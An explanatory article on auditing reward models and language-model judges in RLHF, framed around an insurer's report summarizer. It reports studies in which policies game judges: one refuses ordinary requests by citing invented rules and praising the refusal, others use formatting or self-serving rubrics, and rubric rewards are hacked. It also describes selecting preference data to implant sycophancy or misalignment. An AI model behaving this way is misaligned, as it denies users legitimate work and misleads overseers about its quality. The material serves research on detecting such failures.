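Mistakes that consistently favor one kind of answer can create a new preference. Tired surveyors at the end of a shift may pick whichever summary sounds surer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that such conditions can bias the overall preferences even when every rater works independently, so adding raters who share the condition won't remove the bias. The paper presents this as a plausible and testable source of bias rather than an established cause in any particular model. The insurer could test it by comparing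 labels from the first and last hours of a shift.

Sometimes surveyors disagree because their tastes differ, not because any of them made a mistake. If 60% of surveyors always prefer short summaries and 40% always prefer long ones, the fitted reward gap in favor of short summaries is ln(60/40), or 0.41. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of a short summary by about 58. A policy that began by writing equal numbers of each would end up writing short ones 98% of the time, even though 40% of surveyors prefer long ones.

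Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked for mislabeled and ambiguous pairs in a widely used dataset of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic. They scored the pairs with an open reward model that had trained on them. In 26% of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the response the human had rejected. In 8%, an earlier version that hadn't trained on the dataset had ranked the responses as the human did, so training had reversed a correct ranking.

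GPT-4 Turbo also labeled each response for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness. It agreed with the human 86% of the time on pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked as the human did, but only 34% of the time on pairs that both ranked the other way. Many of the human labels in that second group may be wrong, but the 34% figure is also lowered by close calls, because ties in GPT-4 Turbo's labels counted as failures to agree. The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo could also share a mistake. Pairs on which both contradict the human are a good sample for an auditor to send to a fresh group of surveyors.

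Revel and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the reward model's score. Training on the dataset raised the estimated effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. A regression is quick because it doesn't require rewriting responses, but it controls only for the features included in it. Auditors can use paired edits to check its most suspicious results.

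A small batch of systematically wrong labels at the end of training can distort a reward model's scores in other fields too. Puri and Prakash took the Skywork model that Wang and colleagues had searched and fine-tuned it on 1,000 pairs of medical answers with the harmful answer marked as preferred. It then scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs from seven other fields, such as law and home repairs, up from 0%. On more open-ended questions, the figure was only 17%. Bad labels scattered among millions of good ones would presumably do less damage.

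An auditor relying on an overall benchmark score could easily have missed the change. The model's RewardBench 2 score fell from 83.8 to 78.5, still above the 77.9 of an unmodified sibling based on Qwen. Its safety subscore fell by 11 points, a clearer warning, so the auditor should compare subscores between versions. The auditor should also check the scale of the rewards. In a control run that rewarded politeness instead of harm, the average reward gap between sound and harmful advice shrank from 37 points to 3. With β unchanged, the KL penalty would be about twelve times as strong relative to that gap as before.

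### Traits that no single comparison shows

Someone who reads the right pair carefully can see any of these label problems, but subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, leaves no such pair to find. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports subliminal learning when all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model, were trained. This contradicts the earlier conclusion of Nief and colleagues that it depends on LoRA.

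Transfer also occurred between different models, but it was much weaker. When the teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students became more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal than every control model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. Between Pythia and OLMo, which is from a different family, only 14% of students did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. These are small models learning to imitate numbers, so the results don't show how much a reward model would absorb.

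*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference labels can pass a judge's bias to the model trained on them. A neutral model wrote five continuations of each number sequence, and a second copy, instructed to love cats, acted as the judge. The researchers measured how much those instructions raised the probability of each continuation, then labeled the one with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. They trained the neutral model on these pairs with DPO and, for comparison, trained another copy with the labels swapped. The model trained on the original labels was more likely than the swapped-label copy to choose cats on 82% of the test questions. The figures were 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 50% would mean no effect.

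The paper describes this as one bit of information per pair, but there are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst from five continuations, which is about 4.3 bits. In most pipelines, a judge instead reads two answers and names the better one. When Magistrali and colleagues tried that with the same judge, the figures were 0%, 12% and 34%, so the labels mostly pushed in the wrong direction. A judge from an earlier subliminal-learning study, which already had a strong bias, did better for lions and pandas but not for cats. On this evidence, an ordinary judge's labels transmit hidden traits only weakly.

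Selecting which pairs to keep is a stronger one. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an ordinary preference dataset and a system prompt that describes a trait. They give each pair the score

$$\big[\log p(y_w\mid x,s)-\log p(y_l\mid x,s)\big]-\big[\log p(y_w\mid x)-\log p(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $s$ is the system prompt and $p$ is a language model's probability. The score measures how much the system prompt increases the model's preference for the chosen response. They keep the highest-scoring pairs. Each pair has only a tiny connection to the trait, but the connections add up. If 25,000 pairs each push a model by 0.01 in a random direction, the pushes mostly cancel and leave a total of about 1.6. If selection makes them all push the same way, the total is 250.

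*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used this method to select 25,000 of 740,000 public preference pairs for sycophancy, and did the same for misalignment. All five models trained on the selected pairs with DPO showed more of the trait than when trained on random pairs, including four models unrelated to the one that selected the pairs. These experiments trained policies, but a reward model minimizes a loss of the same form, so it could plausibly learn the trait too. An insurer that uses a language model to filter its surveyors' comparisons should save the discarded pairs so that an auditor can compare them with the pairs that passed the filter.

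The same paper offers a method, SALVE, for finding such a trait without knowing what to look for. SALVE searches for a readable system prompt that would make the data more probable. On number sequences from models instructed to love an animal, 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt that named the animal. On the selected preference pairs, at least one search in three produced a prompt that revealed the trait for almost every model, while random pairs almost always gave generic prompts. The prompts can also contain invented material, such as a mention of carbohydrates in a prompt about sycophancy, so the auditor should treat them as hypotheses to test with paired edits.

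### Reward models with labeled scores

A reward model that outputs one number gives the auditor little to read. ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, instead predicts separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and a small gating network decides how much each one counts for a given prompt:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k g_k(x)\,s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for quality $k$ and $g_k$ is its weight. If the insurer's reward model worked this way, the auditor could tell whether a summary scored higher because of "faithfulness" or "clarity", and whether the weights changed for reports with bad news.

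But a developer can give a score any name. Suppose the two scores have equal weight and the engineers fit only their total to the surveyors' picks. Adding any quantity to the first score and subtracting it from the second leaves the total unchanged, so the engineers can't tell from the picks which score measures faithfulness. Collecting a separate rating for each quality, as ArmoRM's developers did, helps establish what each score measures. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because a surveyor who likes a summary may rate everything about it highly.

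Paired edits can test the names. An edit that damages one quality should lower that score and leave the others roughly alone. Suppose the auditor makes three edits to good summaries and gets these average changes:

| Edit | "Faithfulness" | "Clarity" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the surveyor's doubts about the roof | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Change "the roof is sound" to "the roof is leaking" | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Shuffle the sentences | −0.9 | −1.1 |

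The "faithfulness" score barely changes when a summary omits something or says something false, but it falls sharply when the summary becomes hard to read, so it is mostly a second measure of clarity. An auditor who relied on the score's name would have concluded that the reward model rewards accuracy.

Separating an unwanted quality from the rest of the reward can make a reward model less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that did this with length. The correlation between reward and length fell, but so did overall accuracy, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people favored the longer response. The length score had presumably captured some of what made those responses better.

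Labeled scores make a reward model easier to audit only if someone tests the weights and checks that each score measures the quality its label names. The input to the insurer's reward model stops at page 40, so none of its scores, whatever the label, can measure faithfulness to later pages.

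## Testing a reward model after a policy has been trained on it

A reward model that passes every test on existing summaries can still reward bad summaries that only a policy trained on it would write. The auditor should therefore also train a policy on the reward model, at least briefly, and examine what that policy writes.

### How far optimization can go

Stiennon and colleagues saw this failure in their Reddit summarizer. They optimized policies to widely varying degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. The same thing happened when they optimized ROUGE, a formula based on the words a summary shares with a reference,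 so the problem isn't specific to neural evaluators.

Tracing the decline in detail takes more human comparisons than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

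Their curves use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it at N = 60,000. With made-up constants $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, it gives:

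| N | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and its entire gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches $e^2$ (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. An auditor can't apply a safe KL divergence for one method to the other, because reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL divergence for the same improvement. The relation between proxy and gold scores was more similar across the two methods.

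Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would still rise by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score, and would never fall. So the proxies' errors must have had some other structure that the policy could exploit.

The KL penalty did less than is usually claimed. In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, regardless of model size.

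*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula for overoptimization also fits DPO and similar methods, which train without a reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Adding a length correction didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed:

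$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. With 10,000 comparisons and $p$ = 1%, the logarithm is 5.3, so a KL divergence beyond 5.3 can't raise the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only 20%. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the prediction explained 97–99% of the variation. Their formula gives a ceiling on the gain but doesn't describe the fall.

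Apart from Stiennon and colleagues' result, all of this evidence uses another model's judgment as the ground truth. If the gold model and the proxy share a flaw, a policy that exploits it raises both scores, so there is no drop in the gold score to reveal it. The insurer's surveyors would still have to check some summaries themselves.

### A length penalty that changed something else

When developers notice that a policy has learned a bad habit, they often try to remove the reward model's bonus for it. They usually test the corrected reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses such as a benchmark, but the correction takes effect on the policy-induced distribution, the responses that the policy produces after optimization. A correction can fail when the policy loses the targeted habit but moves towards another unwanted one, which Lamparth and colleagues call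 reward bias substitution.

They demonstrated it with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using the Skywork reward model in which Wang and colleagues had found a bonus for triple spaces. For every 100 tokens in a response, they subtracted λ points from the reward (this λ has nothing to do with the critic's). They ran four random seeds at each of three settings:

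| Average result | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence–correctness AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test, while TriviaQA requires the model to write its own answers. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its TriviaQA answer is right. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean stated confidence is uninformative.

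At λ = 8, the model claimed to be 84% sure on average but was right 41% of the time, a gap of 43 points, compared with 24 points without the penalty. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting model on these measures, so the penalty caused the wider gap. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this and concluded that the penalty worked. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a right answer when a user objected, showed no significant change.

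The evidence that the optimization shifted specifically to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether confident answers earned more reward after the penalty. Their explanation is plausible, because hedging makes answers longer and Fein and colleagues had already found that reward models of this kind give hedged answers lower scores. But the penalty could have reduced accuracy in some other way, and the experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

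The insurer has reason to worry about this too, because a length penalty meant to remove padding would also favor leaving out doubt. For example, it would favor "The roof is sound" over the longer "The surveyor could not confirm the roof's condition".

### Why no fixed test set is enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a richer benchmark wouldn't solve the problem, even if it included the true reward of every response. For example, suppose the insurer's reward model scores a summary by adding its length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, and only accuracy has any real value. The correction removes length from the sum. The three features are unrelated in the benchmark's summaries, so the correction looks perfect there. The new score ignores length and depends on confidence and accuracy exactly as before.

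The effect on training depends on how the features go together in the starting model's own summaries. If they are normally distributed, training to the optimum moves the average of a feature $\phi$ by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\, r)}{\beta}$$

where the covariance is over the starting model's summaries of a report. A reward for length therefore also pushes up whatever tends to accompany length. Removing it changes the average of another feature by $-\rho/\beta$, where ρ is that feature's correlation with length.

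The table shows four possible starting models, with β = 1 to keep the numbers simple. The cases follow the proof, except that the correlation with confidence is negative so that confidence rises, as it did in the experiment.

| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
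| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real fix |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, but with more confidence |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Displaced bias |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction, the benchmark and the true reward are the same in all four rows. Any score computed from the benchmark, such as ranking accuracy, remaining dependence on length or correlation with the true reward, is therefore also the same in every row and can't be used to distinguish the outcomes.

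The proof relies on changing the starting model while the audit set stays fixed, so it doesn't rule out that an auditor who knows the starting model could predict the outcome. If the audit set consists of the starting model's own summaries, the auditor can measure the correlations in the table directly. An auditor who also knows β can weight each summary by $\exp(r/\beta)$, as the formula for the optimum does, and calculate the weighted averages of the features and true reward. By doing this with both the original and the corrected reward, the auditor can estimate what the correction will change.

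That estimate is unreliable when the optimum favors summaries that the starting model rarely writes. At β = 0.1, a summary that scores one point above the others gets about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times the weight of each. Even with 1,000 summaries of the same report, the estimate would depend almost entirely on that one summary.

The second theorem covers direct measurement. The auditor measures how the true reward, and every unwanted feature that the correction didn't target, change between the policy trained on the original reward and the policy trained on the corrected one. These measurements are always enough to identify the outcome, almost by definition, because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by those same changes. The theorem is still useful as a list of what an auditor has to collect: outputs from both policies, a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of unwanted features.

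The list of features to measure is the weakest part of this test. Lamparth and colleagues report that when Miao and colleagues (2025) reran a length penalty on three other models, quality still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues traced the remaining problem to over-cautious refusals, which an auditor tracking only length, confidence and sycophancy could have missed. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise developers to claim only "no substitution within the measured panel". An automated search like Wang and colleagues' can find candidate features to add to the list, but the auditor then has to measure them in the trained policy's outputs.

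Averages can also hide a change in a listed feature. If a policy becomes more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right, its average confidence may not change. AUROC would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from reward models or preference training. None gave enough evidence to show that its method had removed a bias without displacing it. Twelve reported that the trained policy improved but didn't track enough other features. Thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on a trained policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

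In the remaining five, quality fell in at least one setting. For example, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested, as a baseline, a method that balances the preference data by length. The resulting policy wrote 125 tokens on average, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning. A GPT-4o judge preferred its responses in 25% of comparisons and its rival's in 45%. Two of the five failures come from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. The survey mostly documents missing measurements, so it doesn't show that most of the 30 methods fail.

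The retests covered two length corrections on five reward models. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 responses and the reward model picked one. The first correction, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it. The second is Fein and colleagues' linear probe for length. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent test of the probe.

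The first correction did what it was designed to do. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between score and length across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only ever compares responses to the same prompt, and there the results were different:

| Average over five reward models | Uncorrected | Curve subtracted | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
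| Size of score–length correlation within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| The same, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| GSM8K accuracy of the chosen responses | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Correcting scores for length can remove the correlation between length and score across reports but create one within each report. In a made-up example, a short report has summaries of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and a long report has summaries of 300 and 400 words that both score 3. Scores don't vary with length within either report, but the best-fitting line across all four summaries rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line leaves the 100-word summary 0.8 points ahead of the 200-word one. At β = 0.1, this difference would multiply the odds of the shorter summary over the longer one by $e^8$, or about 3,000.

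Lamparth and colleagues also compared the responses chosen by the corrected and uncorrected reward models on AlpacaEval, adjusting for length. Subtracting the curve made the choices significantly better for two reward models and worse for two. The win rates for this method were all between 48% and 52%, but the researchers used the same setting for every model, and tuning it for each one may improve the results. The probe improved the choices for four reward models and worsened them for one, where its win rate was 46.2%.

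### Benchmark rank and training results

A benchmark that can't certify a correction might still help the insurer choose a reward model. The best evidence that Lamparth and colleagues cite comes from Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025). They trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, optimized a policy against each, and scored every policy with the other reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the outcome of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (1 would mean identical rankings), but reward models with similar accuracy produced substantially different policies.

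Those correlations may make the benchmark look more predictive than it is. Graded label noise is used to make reward models differ in quality, whereas the leading models on a public leaderboard are often only a few points apart, so rank probably predicts less among them.

Ivison and colleagues (2024) used four reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average on later tests, and one that scored 73.6 produced the policy with the highest. This is weak evidence because the four averages were within 1.2 points of each other, each came from a single run, and the runs with larger reward models used a lower KL penalty.

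A benchmark can also miss an improvement. Shen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a reward model to respond more consistently to changes in instructions. Its accuracy on preference tests changed by at most one point, yet people rated the policy trained on it as useful 57.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the policy trained on the original. This result also comes from a single run. The insurer can reasonably use a benchmark to discard poor reward models, then train a short policy with each of the remaining two or three.

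### Warning signs during training

Gao and colleagues could see the gold score peak because their gold model scored everything. The insurer can't ask surveyors to do that at every checkpoint, so a warning sign that takes less of their time would help. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) proposes one based on controlled edits. Some edits change features that a policy could exploit, such as formatting, and a separate check confirms that the meaning is unchanged. If a policy's gains depend on those features rather than on content, the method flags it for gaming the evaluator.

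On 1,200 human-annotated language-model outputs from four tasks, 74.2% of the method's flags were correct (its precision), and it caught 78.6% of the gaming (its recall). On 2,156 episodes from other reinforcement learning tasks, precision was 78.4% and recall was 81.7%. Akter and colleagues report that in the language-model tests, warning signs appeared before quality declined.

The precision would be lower where gaming is rare. If a fifth of the annotated outputs were gaming the evaluator, the two figures imply that the method wrongly flags about 7% of honest outputs. At that rate, if only 2% of the insurer's summaries were gaming, roughly four flags in five would be false alarms. A rise in the share of flagged summaries from one checkpoint to the next is therefore more informative than any single flag, and the insurer can use it to decide when to send a batch to the surveyors.

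### Running the test

The auditor can start with best-of-N, which takes the least compute because it involves no training. The auditor generates 64 summaries of each of several hundred reports with the starting model, keeps the one the reward model scores highest for each report, and compares these with randomly drawn summaries. To test a correction to the reward model, the auditor repeats the selection from the same summaries with the corrected version.

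Choosing from 64 drafts produces a KL divergence of only 3.2 and can't reveal habits that never appear in those drafts. A short GRPO or PPO run with the planned β moves the policy further from its starting point. The auditor should save checkpoints during the run, because the final policy won't show whether quality peaked halfway through.

Both tests need a second starting model from a different family, because in the four-row table the starting model alone determined whether the correction worked. The result for the model the insurer plans to ship matters most. The other result indicates whether the insurer can keep the same reward model when it next changes its base model.

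For every policy, the auditor should track at least four things:

| Measure | In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment | For the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens per response to held-out prompts | Words per summary |
| Confidence | Stated probability of being right, and its AUROC | Share of the surveyor's doubts that the summary keeps |
| Sycophancy | Right answers abandoned after "Are you sure?" | Correct summaries changed after an objection |
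| Accuracy | TriviaQA and MMLU | Errors and omissions that surveyors find using the full report |

The accuracy check can't come from the reward being optimized or from a judge model that grades by the same criteria.

Extra seeds reduce uncertainty more than extra test questions do. At λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 0.29 to 0.52, although 1,000 questions are enough to measure a single policy to within about 0.03. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from differences between the four training runs, so an insurer that trained only one policy could easily have got an unusually good result by chance.

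If a correction lowers accuracy, the auditor should retry it at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its strength. If any of these settings improves on the uncorrected policy, that suggests the original correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carries real information about quality or correlates with it in the starting model's summaries. The auditor should also record the standard deviation of the reward scores before and after the correction. If the standard deviation shrinks and β stays the same, the policy may look better behaved only because it has moved less from the starting model.

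## Checking a language-model judge and its rubric

Suppose the insurer replaces its reward model, which gave auditors only a number, with a language-model judge. The judge receives the inspection report, a summary and a rubric with criteria such as "states the condition of the roof". For each criterion, it writes a one-sentence explanation that an auditor can read, then marks the criterion as met or not met.

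A judge's explanations are a poor guide to why a summary scored well. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added superficial cues to judges' inputs and found that the explanations rarely mentioned them, even when the verdicts changed sharply. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies judges of summaries, cites earlier experiments in which language models used hidden cues to answer questions but left them out of their written reasoning. An auditor who reads 500 explanations and finds no mention of length therefore can't conclude that length doesn't affect the score. Paired edits test that directly, as they do for a reward model.

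The judge's explanations are more useful as claims to check. If the judge marks a criterion as met because "the summary mentions uncertainty about the roof", the auditor can look for that mention in the summary.

### The judge that rewarded refusals

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason before scoring are better for training other models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges on about 164,000 scored examples. Some learned to output a score directly, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained further with a reward for matching its scores.

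The researchers used the fitted judges to train three small language models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Most of the policies ended up with nearly the highest possible score from the judge that trained them. The gold judge also scored their responses to 1,000 new prompts. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| Fitted judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
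|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on the fixed test set didn't predict the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies whose gold scores fell, while a judge with agreement nearly four points lower produced policies whose gold scores kept rising. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. KL penalties between 0.001 and 0.1 didn't prevent it either.

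Liu and colleagues found that the rising scores were misleading when they read the responses. They inspected 100 from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule against it, and added text praising the refusal as though the response had already ended. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on the habits of successful people, it replied that its platform banned essays.

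The gold judge gave that refusal a 9. Its instructions included a check for content designed to win a high score, and it found none. In its reasoning, it also treated the invented rule as real, so anyone who compared that reasoning with the request could have spotted the mistake. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still missed it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses. The 8B policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a result that placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. A policy trained with a judge that compares pairs did well on both creative writing and technical questions. It extended the user's request with requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 marked down the other answer for not meeting them.

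A stronger second judge can therefore miss the same problem as the judge used in training, whereas a person who reads a single answer would see that it refuses a harmless request. The experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have made the same mistake, because the successful judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning and GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer.

### Plausible answers and correct answers

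In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested judges from other companies. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without access to the correct ones. Two rounds of DPO trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou also compared every final answer with the known solution, but kept this check out of the training and all prompts.

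The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The acceptance rate didn't become inflated in a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - \text{accuracy} \;=\; (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a$$

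No judge can accept more than 100% of answers, so for a given accuracy this ceiling can't be exceeded, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It is still useful for deciding where to look, because the gap can reach 80 points when a policy is right 20% of the time but only 16 points when it is right 84% of the time.

The 74-point gap also depended on Zhou's deliberate choice to make the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. When the policy was allowed to reason, it started at 84% accuracy on a related test and the gap was only 9 points. Chance also played a part, since the gap widened in three of five runs when a Gemma model served as both policy and judge.

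Judges from other families accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training, although none of them had taken part in it:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

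The judges' individual leniency explains most of the last row, which Zhou attributes to a shared blind spot. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of the wrong answers. Shared mistakes added about 8 percentage points. Using the judges' unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%.

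The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. When it was told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, it accepted 72% of wrong answers. Requiring it to write its own answer first reduced this to 1.2%, even though it could still see the policy's answer. Zhou used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy didn't improve.

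The method requires a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap for an 8B judge but increased it for a 1.7B judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong. Zhou tested only tasks where a final answer or a program's test results could be checked. The insurer could have its judge list a report's defects and doubts before reading the summary, but the insurer would need to test whether this works for free text.

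### A judge won over by formatting

Even a judge that has the correct answer can be fooled. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in a set of 16 training runs. In one, GPT-4o compared a 4B Qwen3 model's answers to trivia-style questions with the correct answers and rewarded those it judged correct. The model's score on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then jumped to about 95%.

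Su sampled 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses as correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training chart. Grading the same responses five times gave nearly identical results, which ruled out random error. The model had started writing longer responses with headers, bullet points and sections labeled "Key context".

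To test whether formatting was the cause, Su asked GPT-4o to add headers and bullets to several models' responses without changing the answers, then graded them again. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The test compares the same responses before and after reformatting, but GPT-4o may have corrected some answers in the process, which could also have raised the score. The post doesn't report how many reformatted responses contained the reference answer, a count that would have shown whether this happened.

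Su then replaced the long grading prompt, which was full of worked examples, with a five-line one and never saw the problem again. This is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it. If one run in 16 goes wrong by chance, 20 runs would all be clean 28% of the time.

### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A bad response can score well on a rubric because the judge misapplied a criterion or because the rubric lacks a criterion that would have penalized the response. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

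One set of training runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. They also had the panel compare the trained and starting models without a rubric, rating overall quality from 1 to 7.

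| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 76–83% | 92% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality without the rubric, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality without the rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

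With the weak judge, the increases in wrongly credited criteria matter more than the starting levels, because a judge that makes random mistakes will keep crediting some criteria wrongly even if the policy never learns to exploit it.

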